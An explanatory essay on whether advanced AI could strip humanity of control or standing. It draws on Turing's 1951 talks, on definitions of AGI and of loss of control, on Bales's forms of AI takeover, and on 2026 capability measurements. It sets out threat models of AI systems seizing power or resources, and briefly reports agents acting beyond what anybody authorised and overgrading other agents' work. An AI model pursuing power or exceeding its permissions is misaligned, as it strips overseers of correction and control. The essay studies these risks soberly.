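# Advanced AI, Human Control and Humanity's Standing: Is There a Threat, and What Does the Debate Assume?

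## What is the claim, and why does it contain two different worries?

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a machine that could do all the kinds of intellectual work that people do. Several large companies are trying to build one, and many people think that success would worsen humanity's position in the world. This claim is older than the term "artificial intelligence", which dates from 1955. The British mathematician Alan Turing made it twice on BBC radio in 1951, and he described a different loss each time.

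In the first talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, broadcast by the BBC on 15 May 1951, Turing asked where people would stand if machines came to think more intelligently than they did. Even if people could keep control, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", he said "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled". He compared this with the possibility that pigs or rats might one day overtake us. He thought few people would dispute that possibility in theory, but few worried about it because we have lived with these animals for so long without their growing much cleverer. He took the possibility of machines overtaking us more seriously, and thought that if it happened at all, it would almost certainly be within a thousand years.

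The second talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), went out on the programme *The '51 Society*. In this one, Turing does not suppose that people can keep control by switching off the power. Once machines could learn, he expected them to "outstrip our feeble powers" before long. They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. At some stage, therefore, people should expect the machines "to take control", as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*.

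The worry in the first talk is about status, and the worry in the second is about control. Either loss can happen without the other. In the first talk, the humbled species can still switch its machines off. People can also lose control of something that does not outrank them, as when a town fails to hold back a flooding river.

Butler's writings complicate the idea that machines might "take control". In *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*, Taylor and Dorin trace how his view changed. In 1863 he wrote to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, that people were creating their own successors, and that man would become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man". He was cheerful about this because he thought machines would still need people to feed and repair them, and so would probably treat people well. Man would be "probably better off" tame than wild. Two years later he described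 machines as extensions of the human body. By *Erewhon*, in 1872, he had turned gloomy. In it, people pour labour into better machines because it pays and put material comfort ahead of everything else, while their own bodies waste away.

Writers on AI now use "takeover" for the case in which AI systems actively seize power from people. "Disempowerment" is broader and covers any loss of power by people, whether machines take it, people hand it over, or it gradually declines. In Butler's account, people hand over their power little by little for the sake of convenience, so if Turing meant the comparison closely, he was not predicting a revolt.

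### The premise that both worries share

Both worries start from the premise that machines will match people across all the tasks people do and act with some autonomy, and that this will change humanity's position. *Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, states the conclusion in a strong form: if AGI spreads without control, it will replace humans as "Earth's dominant beings". The claims about capability and autonomy describe machines, while the claim about humanity's position is an inference from them and needs its own argument.

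Matching human general competence means being able to do the whole range of tasks that people do, rather than one or a few. A pocket calculator multiplies better than any accountant but does only arithmetic, while the accountant can also read a lease, calm a client and cook dinner. Four academics whose work is the subject of Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* also use this stock example, and they think that today's AI already qualifies as general. Breadth is why the claim concerns humanity as a whole rather than a single trade. In a passage quoted in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom expected specialised software to go on improving, but thought that "additional profound issues" arise only when machines can substitute for humans across the full range of tasks.

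"Everything people do" is vague, though, and the claim depends partly on which tasks count. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* cites the computer scientist Marvin Minsky's 1970 prediction that machines would soon read Shakespeare and grease a car, and the later "coffee test," in which a machine must go into a stranger's house and make coffee. Researchers now mostly leave out physical tasks. *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, counts only non-physical tasks and adds that a general system must be able to learn new ones. Turing would not have objected to leaving out physical tasks, because he hoped that nobody would put great effort into giving machines human bodies.

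The other difficulty is deciding which people to compare machines with. Morris and colleagues call a system "Competent AGI" if it does at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. The physicist Anthony Aguirre sets a much higher standard in *Keep the Future Human* (2025), where "full" AGI performs essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts, which no single human can do. Half the skilled people in a given trade could still outperform a machine that meets the first standard, but almost nobody could outperform one that meets Aguirre's on any cognitive task. Someone who says that machines will "match humans" may have either standard in mind, and a machine that met Aguirre's would be a far bigger blow to people's standing.

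Autonomy is the degree to which a system chooses and carries out steps without a person directing or approving each one. A driverless taxi is more autonomous than a satnav, even if their maps are equally good, because the taxi makes turns itself while the satnav only suggests them to a driver.

Aguirre treats autonomy, generality and intelligence (by which he means competence at cognitive tasks) as separate properties, and general competence in the sense above needs the last two together. Systems with any one of them, or any two, are easy to find or imagine:

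| System | Autonomous | General | Highly capable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot that bids in auctions | yes | no | no |
| Small language model | no | yes | no |
| AlphaGo, the Go-playing program | no | no | yes |
| Self-driving car | yes | no | yes |
| Personal assistant of limited ability | yes | yes | no |
| Passive expert system for all subjects | no | yes | yes |
| Full AGI | yes | yes | yes |

Aguirre thinks the gravest risks belong to the last row. He also admits that the rows are less separate in practice, because pushing hard on one property tends to raise the others, and a very general and capable system may be hard to keep passive. Morris and colleagues put more weight on choice, arguing that greater capability "unlocks" greater autonomy but that designers and users decide how much to grant, and may sensibly grant less than they could. If they are right, a society could build machines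 with general competence and decline to give them autonomy, whereas Aguirre's warning, if it holds, means that the second part of the premise comes with the first even if nobody wants it.

Definitions of AGI show the same split. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, defines AGI in its charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that he meant a machine able to handle the kinds of thinking that people can "typically do", and perhaps other kinds as well. Legg does not mention autonomy, and he does not require the machine to outperform people or do economically valuable work. A system that answered every question as well as a person could, but acted only when asked, might meet Legg's definition but would fail OpenAI's.

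Legg's silence about autonomy looks deliberate, since he co-wrote the Morris paper, which concludes that AGI is "not necessarily synonymous with autonomy". But the contrast is easy to exaggerate. In *System Two Safety*, a talk from December 2023, Legg (2023) defined AGI as "an agent", and an agent at least acts, however closely somebody supervises it. OpenAI has grown vaguer. In *Our principles*, its chief executive, Altman (2026), repeats the mission to make sure that AGI benefits all of humanity but does not say what AGI is.

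### What people might lose

Control is the ability to set attainable goals, change them, and reliably achieve them. A driver with a working car has control because she can pick a town, change her mind halfway, and still reach her new destination.

People use "loss of control" for two quite different troubles. Sometimes they mean that nobody can direct or correct what AI systems do, as when the car's brakes fail. Sometimes they mean that people can no longer steer their own future, and this can happen while every machine does as it is told. Think of the owner of a firm whose manager carries out each instruction to the letter, but who no longer understands the business well enough to give any. Aguirre imagines a chief executive in this position. Her AI system gives good advice over and over again, until her part in the business comes down to clicking "yes, go ahead". (Whether humanity as a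 whole has control even now is a further matter.)

Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what the people responsible for it want. Human organisations often have the same problem. A call centre that pays its staff for each call they close will get short calls and angry customers, even if no employee breaks a rule. Turing saw how this could arise in a machine that only follows orders. In the first talk, he said that people can give orders without knowing what will result, just as a gardener can grow a plant without understanding germination. Aguirre adds the question of whose wishes count. An AI system might be loyal to its user, which could be bad for other people, or it might act for human wellbeing in general and refuse some of what its user asks.

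Misalignment matters mostly to the worry about control. The worry about status does not depend on misalignment, because a perfectly obedient machine may still be better than its owner at everything the owner is proud of.

Relative status is humanity's rank compared with machines, and it too comes in two kinds. One is rank in ability and esteem. The best chess player in a village drops to second when a stronger player moves in. The other is the share of income and influence. A woman who owns half a bakery owns less than half once her partner puts in more money for new shares. Both have suffered a relative loss, which is a lower place or a smaller share of the total without any reduction in what they could do or have before. The chess player still plays as well as before, and the baker's smaller share may earn her more. An absolute loss leaves people able to do or have less than before, as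 when the chess player's memory fails or the bakery burns down. Butler's tame humans of 1863 are better off in absolute terms but have clearly fallen in rank. Definitions can't settle which kind of loss should trouble people more, because that is a question about values.

Morris and colleagues happen to place the two worries at different points on a scale of autonomy that runs from 0, where a person does everything, to 5, where an AI system acts fully on its own. They list "decline of human exceptionalism" as a risk at level 4, where the AI system leads the work and a person gives guidance or does some of the sub-tasks, and misalignment as a risk at level 5. These are the researchers' examples and are not based on measurements. Turing would have put the first risk even lower on the scale, since he expected people to feel humbled even by machines they kept subservient.

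### Whose rank did Turing have in mind?

Turing was partly joking in 1951, and scholars disagree about how much. Jack Copeland, who edited a collection of his papers, called the visions of the future in the two talks "comic-strip stuff". Diane Proudfoot heard "gentle mockery" of people who panic about machines, though with a serious side. Gonçalves (2023), in *Irony with a Point*, thinks both misread Turing. On his reading, Turing was satirising intellectuals who protect their own status, and hoped that thinking machines would turn them into ordinary people and spread power more widely.

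His earliest evidence is a lecture Turing gave to the London Mathematical Society in 1947. Turing divided the people around a computer into "masters", who plan its work, and "servants", who feed it cards, and predicted that the machine would in time take over both jobs. He said the masters might not allow this, and might surround their work with mystery and defend it in "well chosen gibberish". In a 1948 report he listed, among the objections to intelligent machines, an unwillingness to admit that mankind could have rivals in intellectual power, and remarked that intellectual people "have more to lose". In 1950 he mocked the hope that man is necessarily superior and so in no danger of losing "his commanding position", a hope he thought strongest among those who value thinking most. In the second radio talk, the people who oppose the machines are intellectuals afraid for their jobs. Turing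 told them they were probably mistaken, because they would have plenty to do trying to keep up with the machines.

The 1947 lecture is strong evidence for Gonçalves's reading, because there Turing names both the group and the trick he expects it to use. The first radio talk fits less well, since Turing said "as a species", and a clever enough rat would overtake everybody, whatever their job. The 1948 report is mixed evidence, since Turing wrote there that the unwillingness occurs "as much amongst intellectual people as amongst others". So Gonçalves has probably found one real target of the irony, though hardly the only one. The satire does not cancel the forecast, since even Gonçalves believes that Turing thought such machines were possible.

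If he is even partly right, the worry about status may affect some people much more than others. In the same 1947 lecture, Turing mentioned the "girls" who read values off curves and punched them onto cards, and suggested a device that could do it instead. They stood to lose their work to a machine, but not a commanding position, since they had none.

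## What would it mean for humanity to be in control, and is it in control now?

Official definitions of "loss of control" are mostly about control of AI systems, and seldom about people's control of their own future. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by a large international group of experts, the term means AI systems operating outside anyone's control. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes the previous edition, whose definition also includes "no clear path to regaining control".

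The same paper quotes the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which concerns humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This wording does not mention whether they can regain control. If a model ignored a shutdown order on Monday but its operators managed to shut it down on Tuesday, Monday's failure would arguably fall under the EU definition but not under the international one.

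Other definitions also concern losing control of an AI system, but they differ over who loses it. IST's *Q&A* (2026), from the think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, says a human operator loses control when they can no longer prevent or limit bad outcomes once a model departs from its authorised constraints. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) says developers lose control when they can no longer reliably predict or steer what a system does.

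*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, also starts with AI systems outside human control, including cases where people cede control passively. It then warns that AI systems might slowly gain economic, cultural and governmental influence, and recommends discussing how to keep "meaningful human control over institutions". Those institutions would include parliaments and central banks, so the subject has changed from control of machines to control of the future.

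Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, define permanent human disempowerment as humanity losing, for good, both meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term direction and any realistic way to restore it. People might survive and even prosper in this condition.

People can lose control of a machine without losing control of the future. Nobody controls a computer worm that can't be eradicated, but people mostly get on with their lives. Conversely, if every AI company could switch off every model it owned, that would meet all the definitions of control that concern systems, even if nobody dared to use the switch because hospitals and banks had come to depend on the models.

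### Setting goals and getting them

None of these definitions explains what control is. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that most writing on the subject has this gap, and they describe control as setting and getting goals. They add that the result must not be inevitable. Humanity does not control the sunrise, because the sun will come up whatever anybody does. Nor can an honest player control a lottery, since they have no reliable way of winning.

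On this account, a person can be in control without controlling any particular thing, and controlling a thing may not be enough to be in control. The account gives the example of a farmer who cannot cook and so goes hungry after a great harvest. People might therefore stay in control of what they care about without directly controlling every AI system. They might also lose control because AI systems disrupt their lives, even if no AI system gains control of anything.

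Chin and colleagues list four requirements, and an office heating system illustrates the first three:

1. **Setting goals.** Somebody must be able to choose a goal, such as keeping the office between 18 and 22 degrees, and change it when circumstances change.
2. **A control loop.** Something must sense the temperature, decide what to do about it, and intervene by heating or cooling the room. Then it must sense again, because the weather keeps changing.
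3. **Enough capacity to meet disturbances.** A heater that copes in October may fail in a blizzard, and a thermostat that takes one reading a year will fail in any weather. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby called this requirement the law of requisite variety in 1956. Only capacity that the system will actually use counts, so a powerful heater that somebody has set never to run at full power may still be too weak.
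4. **Aligned sub-goals.** Many systems contain people or organisations with goals of their own. A delivery company cannot steer every truck itself, so it sets routes and offers bonuses to make the drivers' goals fit with its own. It doesn't matter to the company if a driver also wants to learn the guitar at weekends.

They also express the idea as a function, f(g, s), whose value is "yes" if the goal g is plausible and the system s for pursuing it is reliable enough. Someone is in control of a particular goal g if they have some system s for which f(g, s) is "yes". Someone is in control generally if they only ever choose pairs of goals and systems that give "yes".

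The first version is useful here because a person can be in control of one goal and not another, so "Is humanity in control?" has no single answer until somebody specifies the goal. The general version gives a perfect score to a person who gives up on everything difficult. Chin and colleagues partly deal with this problem by treating it as a failure of goal setting when people give up after one setback or swap productive goals for unproductive ones, but this requires somebody to judge which goals were worth keeping.

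### A success and a failure

Their example of a working loop for humanity is the repair of the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. People sensed that the layer was thinning because of CFCs, gases then common in fridges and spray cans. They decided to ban them and intervened by putting the ban into effect. The layer has been gradually recovering.

Chin and colleagues apply only the loop to this case, but the history also fits the other requirements. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments set a goal of cutting CFC production, and three years later they reset it to phasing CFCs out. They had enough capacity, because chemical companies could make substitutes and richer countries paid into a fund to help poorer ones switch. The system also survived a disturbance. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again. Researchers traced much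 of the rise to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

The hardest part was fitting sub-goals to the overall goal. Companies wanted profits, which a ban threatened less once they had substitutes to sell. Countries that stayed outside the treaty faced trade restrictions. The fit still wasn't perfect, because some of the substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and governments had to amend the treaty in 2016 to cut those too.

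Chin and colleagues cite war and the nuclear arms race as failures. In the arms race, the American and Soviet governments had both a means of sensing and a stated goal. Their satellites could photograph and count each other's missile silos, and in a 1968 treaty they promised to pursue negotiations towards disarmament. Even so, the world's stock of warheads kept growing, to a peak of more than 60,000 in the 1980s.

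The fourth requirement was the one that humanity failed to meet. Chin and colleagues describe such arms races as prisoner's dilemmas, in which each side does better by arming, whatever the other does, though both would be safer if neither armed. This also broke the loop, because nobody could decide for both sides. Weapons stocks have since fallen by more than three quarters, which suggests that humanity can regain some control after losing it, though it may have survived long enough to do so largely by luck.

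### No seat of authority

The ozone treaty worked because governments built a control loop for that one purpose, but humanity has no general one. Chin and colleagues argue that humanity differs in kind from a company or a state, having "no defined locus of authority", no explicit objectives and no control loop that anybody designed. A company's board can meet and change its strategy, whereas humanity's goals emerge from billions of people who argue, trade, imitate each other and change their minds. The closest thing to an official list of those goals is probably the United Nations' development goals, which governments can ignore.

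This makes it hard to tell when humanity has failed. Chin and colleagues accept that an observer can sometimes infer a group's goals from its behaviour. Mathematicians, for example, never voted to seek mathematical truths, but they clearly do. If the same method applied to everything humanity does, we would have to conclude that humanity wanted the 60,000 warheads it built, and nothing would ever count as a loss of control. Chin and colleagues avoid this by supposing that humanity ideally aims to make things better. Many people would accept that, but it is an assumption about what humanity wants rather than an observation. The ozone case is easier to judge because governments wrote the goal down.

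Having no centre can also be an advantage, because many peoples and institutions tend to fail at different times and for unrelated reasons, so one mistake seldom brings everything down. Chin and colleagues worry that AI could erode this protection. By late 2025, three companies held an estimated 88% of the market for business access to large language models. If people hand more decisions to a few similar models, those models may all make the same mistakes at once.

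They also worry about how humanity's goals form, and cite a 2023 field experiment by Gauthier and colleagues on roughly 5,000 users of the social network X. Turning on the algorithmic feed made people's political attitudes more conservative, and the change persisted after they went back to a chronological feed. This is decent evidence that an algorithm can shift what people want even if it wasn't designed to rule them. It is much weaker evidence about humanity's goals as a whole, since people also get their views from parents, schools, churches and newspapers, and newspaper owners influenced political attitudes long before such algorithms existed.

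### Was humanity ever in control?

People who warn about losing control of the future usually assume that humanity has it now. The philosopher Toby Ord says so outright in *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (Nautilus, 2020), an extract from his book *The Precipice*: "Humanity is currently in control of its own fate." He contrasts people with chimpanzees and blackbirds, which cannot choose their futures, and attributes the difference to our mental abilities.

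As a comparison with other animals, this is hard to dispute. Whether chimpanzees survive in the wild depends heavily on what people do about forests and hunting, while no other animal has a similar influence on human survival. But humanity could have more control than other animals and still have rather little. Elsewhere in *The Precipice*, Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in six, with most of that risk coming from human activity. So he can hardly mean that humanity reliably gets what it wants. He seems to mean that the outcome depends on human choices, which is a weaker claim than control in Chin and colleagues' sense.

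Whittlestone and Clarke (2022) write in *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* that people's attempts to shape the world are at present "the only goal-directed process influencing the future". Other animals pursue goals too, but nothing else plans on a scale that matters. Whittlestone and Clarke argue that more automated decision-making would change this if AI became good enough that people wanted it to do most of the economy's work, and if people did not understand the systems well enough to be sure of their aims.

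People can be the only ones steering and still steer badly. If two people fight over the wheel of a car, they are the only goal-directed influence on where it goes, but it may well end up in a ditch. So Whittlestone and Clarke's claim could be true even if humanity has never been in control.

The engineer Edward A. Lee gave roughly that reply in 2021, when, as Chin and colleagues report, he argued that we never had control and therefore cannot lose it. Some theorists of social systems go further. Drawing on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, Watson and Brezovec wrote in 2025, in work Chin and colleagues also discuss, that nobody can command a political system or an economy from outside. Outsiders can only "perturb" such a system, which then responds according to its own logic. On this view, the effects of a new law depend on how the society responds to it.

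Chin and colleagues reply that the disagreement is largely about words. Watson and Brezovec recommend observing how a system works and shaping its conditions instead of issuing orders. A shepherd with a dog similarly gets a flock through a gate without directing each sheep. Chin and colleagues add that if every influence counts as mere perturbation, people lose the words to distinguish a society that can steer towards its goals from one that cannot.

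The ozone treaty supports this reply. It changed what companies could sell and where countries could trade, and the result was close to what governments intended. If you can perturb a system so that it reliably does what you want, you control it in every sense that matters. The reply is weaker where nobody can predict the effect of a perturbation, as in much of politics. Lee's objection therefore seems right about many, but not all, of humanity's largest goals.

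Even if Lee is right about all of them, people would still have things to lose, because some influence is better than none. Humanity could lose its ability to perturb its institutions at all, or to notice a mistake and try something else. It could lose its position as the only large-scale planner and have to contend with machines whose plans conflict with its own. Individuals could also lose control of smaller matters, such as finding work or raising a family, where most of them do sometimes get what they set out to get. If Lee is right, "losing control" is a poor name for these losses, but that wouldn't make them any less bad.

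### Three forms of disempowerment

Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, largely avoids this difficulty by writing about power and influence, which people plainly do have. Bales, a philosopher, distinguishes three forms that disempowerment might take if AI systems seized power:

- **Domination** means that AI systems have illegitimate power over people, where power over someone is the ability to make them do what they otherwise would not. A basketball coach has power over the players, but with their consent and for their benefit, so this is not domination.
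- **Incapacitation** means that AI systems undermine people's power to build good lives, with food, shelter, friends and some meaning.
- **Disenfranchisement** means that humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

Incapacitation is close to what Chin and colleagues would call a loss of control by individuals, and disenfranchisement is a loss of control of the future. Domination fits their scheme less well. A servant with a kind master may achieve every goal he sets himself, and Chin and colleagues would have to say that he is in control of those goals, even though his master could stop him at any time. Bales notes that some philosophers count this power as domination even when it is unused, though he concentrates on cases where it is exercised.

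Humanity can keep its influence even when almost every person has none. If a single human dictator ruled the world, humanity would not be disenfranchised in Bales's sense, because a human would still be making the decisions.

Bales assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems will acquire a great deal of power and will not care about human flourishing. He argues that people would not automatically lose power as a result. A researcher who cures cancer becomes rich and able to do more, and the patients can do more too. Everybody's power to do things can grow at once. Illegitimate power over someone is different, because when one side has it, the other is subject to it. Arguments that AI will take over usually show only that machines would want the power to do things, and they need a further step to show that humans would be disempowered.

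That step varies with the form. For domination, it might be enough that AI systems are capable and numerous, and run crucial military and economic systems, so that they could force people to obey if they chose. It is less clear whether they would use that power, which would be active domination. A weak system could not do it, while an extremely strong one might have no use for human labour and nothing to fear from human resistance. Active domination therefore needs capabilities in between, in what Bales calls the "Goldilocks zone", and he is unsure that this zone exists. Force must also work better for an AI system than trade. A system that has a use for human workers could hire them, without risking a fight against people who have AI systems of their own.

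Large-scale incapacitation depends more on the machines' goals. Bales compares a stock-trading system that has to advise on one trade within the next minute with one that has to make as much money as possible, by any method and with no time limit. The first needs few resources and has little reason to take anyone else's, but the second can always use more. If it could seize nearly everything, people might be left without the means to live. It would not need to give them orders, so this route doesn't depend on a Goldilocks zone. Very many systems with modest aims might together do similar damage, as locusts do, but Bales leaves that case aside.

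To disenfranchise humanity by takeover, an AI system would also usually need goals that reach far into the future and across society, because a system with a small task has little reason to influence where civilisation goes. The system would then need enough power to decide that direction whatever people preferred. In one of Bales's scenarios, people keep most of Earth's resources and live well there, while AI systems run the rest of the galaxy. Humanity would be largely disenfranchised but not incapacitated, and Bales leaves it somewhat open whether "disempowerment" is the right word.

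Any of the three can be mild or severe, and the severe versions would require the most from AI systems. People might suffer some domination, or lose some of their say, while they still own property, can shut down some systems and can ally with others. Everybody would lose the means of a decent life, or all influence over the future, only if each of those defences failed almost everywhere. Bales lists ten claims that bear on the case for radical disempowerment, including claims about how ambitious AI systems' goals are, how capable and numerous the systems become, and whether force works better than cooperation. Not all ten have to be true, but he thinks that the case is notably weaker without them and that the existing arguments for them are speculative. He guesses that AI systems will not seek power insatiably.

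This high bar applies only to takeover. People could also give up their influence through many separate decisions to rely on AI. This process, known as gradual disempowerment, would not require machines strong enough to seize control.

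## How close are AI systems to doing everything people do, on their own?

By late 2026 AI systems had answered mathematical questions that no one had been able to answer, but they still failed at most of the freelance jobs that researchers gave them. Assessments of their general competence therefore depend heavily on which tasks researchers measure, and those have mostly been software tasks.

### What a 27-hour horizon means

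The best-known measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR times skilled people on tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and gives the same tasks to AI agents, which are models that can use tools and work through many steps on their own. It then estimates each model's 50% time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

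To find that length, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, researchers fit a logistic curve to each model's results. It can be written like this:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time a skilled person needs, h is the model's horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, estimates that on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, the best public models have roughly a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person 27 hours. If the odds of success halved each time task length doubled (k = 1, chosen for easy arithmetic), such a model would have an 80% chance at a task of just under seven hours and a 20% chance at one of 108 hours.

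The 27 hours refers to how long the tasks take people, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The model's chance of success also varies among tasks of that length, rather than being even on each one. METR gives the example of GPT-5, an older OpenAI model with a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

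The people in the comparison are also skilled but new to the project. Somebody who had worked on the same code for years might need far less time. A thousand one-hour problems are not equivalent to a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one.

Kinniment and colleagues found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continued for a year, a 27-hour horizon would grow to about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

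METR's measurements are less reliable for the longest tasks. According to a Russian news report on the update (Antipov, 2026, *ИИ уже обгоняет программистов. Но есть одна проблема, которую не решить кодом*), METR added 36 harder tasks to 222 older ones, and for 31 of the 36 it relied on specialists' estimates of how long a human would take because full trials would have cost too much. Even if every one of those estimates were double the true time, the models' true horizon would be half as long as reported, a difference of only about four months of progress or less at the current pace.

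### Proofs and judgement

A bigger limitation is that Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics. A computer can check answers in these fields, so developers can train a model on its own successes and failures.

AI systems have produced remarkable results in mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that their AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about how hard a famous logic problem is. Many other results had depended on it. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal model found the core algorithm with no human input. Retraction Watch reported that earlier that month OpenAI had posted manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) adds that the model had been given about 4,000 problems,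 mostly with a single prompt, so it solved or made progress on about one in eleven. That rate would be far too low for accounting, but it is excellent for research, because a proof that passes the check stays proved and failed attempts do little harm.

METR also tested agents on tasks that call for judgement. Its staff asked them to design new tests of AI ability and considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Antipov reports that the agents kept proposing tests that a computer could score, even when researchers had asked for something else. Agents also scored other agents' work too highly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored some work by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra an average of 0.2 higher than a human expert did, on a scale from 0 to 1.

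These gaps may not last. A year earlier, every model fell clearly short at designing tests, but the newest are close to acceptable. In another exercise, models graded critiques of philosophical arguments. The best did better than METR's estimate for experts who had five minutes to think, though none matched experts who had fifteen.

### Whole jobs

Most paid work is messier than METR's tasks. A client wants something vague, changes the brief, and judges the result by looking at it. The Remote Labor Index tries to measure how well AI agents do this kind of work, using real commissions in design, architecture, video, data analysis and other fields. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, researchers gathered 240 projects, worth $600 each on average, from 358 freelancers. Human judges compare the agent's work with a paid professional's and count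 the project as automated if the agent's work is at least as good.

When the index came out, the best agent completed six of the projects, or 2.5%. Less than eight months later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 completed 38, or 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic has since released stronger models, so the share is probably higher now.

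In one failed project, a client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone, and Fable 5 produced a decent ring with clumsy prongs. Another client wanted a floor plan and pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the actual 3D model was a crude mass of shapes. The researchers' automated judge tended to miss such flaws. It passed about 18% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed about 6%.

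For projects on the index, the time a person needs is a poor guide to how hard the work is for an agent. Agents did no worse on projects that had taken people longer, and possibly did a little better. They could finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe music or test a fast-moving video game. METR's 27-hour figure therefore doesn't apply to office work in general, and METR itself warns against reading it that way.

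Even in software, the tasks AI agents can complete on their own are shorter in real work than in tests. OpenAI measured its own agents on research tasks that its employees had assigned. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents finished 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours without help, which suggests an even chance of success at around two or three hours. It also reports that they failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to running trained models.

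Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses such data to compare METR's chart with what OpenAI and Google see for equally capable models. Naam calculates that, for tasks agents complete 80% of the time, the task lengths extrapolated from the chart are 33 times longer than what OpenAI sees internally and 41 times longer than what Google sees.

An 80% success standard exaggerates the large gap these ratios suggest. Employees give agents some requests that are muddled or that nobody could fulfil. If such requests made up more than a fifth of the total at every task length, even a perfect agent would have no 80% horizon. Naam discusses this objection, and is surely right that real work is harder than the tests. Neither point shows that progress on real work is slow, and rising scores on the Remote Labor Index suggest that it isn't.

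### Machines in the physical world

The best evidence on physical work comes from driving. Waymo's cars give more than half a million rides a week with nobody at the wheel. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, November 2026) reports the company's finding that, over more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. This is Waymo's own analysis, but the sample and the gap are both large.

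On 11 November, though, California barred the cars from freeways. Several had driven into a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get round highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said that nobody was hurt, and paused its driverless freeway rides across the country. The cars are better than people at avoiding collisions in ordinary driving, but worse at handling some rare situations that even a new driver would understand, such as police cars blocking the road.

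Driving is also only one physical job. A robotaxi can't carry its passenger's suitcase upstairs, and its ability to drive brings it no closer to making coffee in a stranger's kitchen. A machine that did everything people do would have to manage these tasks too, unless we leave physical tasks out of the definition, as Morris and colleagues do.

### Able to, or allowed to?

California's decision changed how much the cars did on their own without changing how well they drove. A system's ability to act unaided and its permission to do so can therefore change independently.

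Morris and colleagues published a scale of AI autonomy from 0 to 5. The system is a tool at level 1, a consultant that contributes only when asked at level 2, and an equal collaborator at level 3. It takes the lead at level 4 and is fully autonomous at level 5. The levels describe a working arrangement, so one model can be at different levels for different people. It is a consultant to someone who asks it which flight to book, and close to level 5 for someone who lets it spend money unsupervised.

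Many people have now chosen something like the second arrangement. In December 2026 OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers who pay $20 a month. Dots can browse the web unprompted, send email and buy things through whatever accounts the user connects, Fortune reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. Meta's chief executive said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up its rival agent, Muse, within a month and a half, according to the broadcaster CNA. The number of accounts does not show how much people let the agent do. Still, people gave agents access to their messages and money while agents were failing at most freelance jobs, so they evidently did not wait for agents to become generally competent.

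Companies can also give a system less autonomy than it could handle. In September OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at the company still choose the priorities and decide whether to release a model. OpenAI plans a full automated researcher by March 2028, also under human supervision. It is unclear how much control that supervision will give people, since the supervisors could end up like Aguirre's chief executive, who only clicks to approve.

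Permission sets a limit only if the system respects it, and in 2026 some agents went well beyond what anybody had authorised.

### Is "everything" the right threshold?

The premise is false at the end of 2026 if it requires machines to do everything that people do. That offers little reassurance, because several routes to a loss of control require much less.

The clearest example is AI research itself. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses a threshold called the Superhuman AI Researcher. A company reaches it, roughly, when it would rather keep its AI researchers and lose all its human ones than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. Such a system would not need to be able to drive a car or design an engagement ring. But if it improved its successors quickly enough, people might have little time to understand or correct them, and the successors might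 also learn the remaining human tasks. All the forecasters involved expect a company to reach this threshold in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down.

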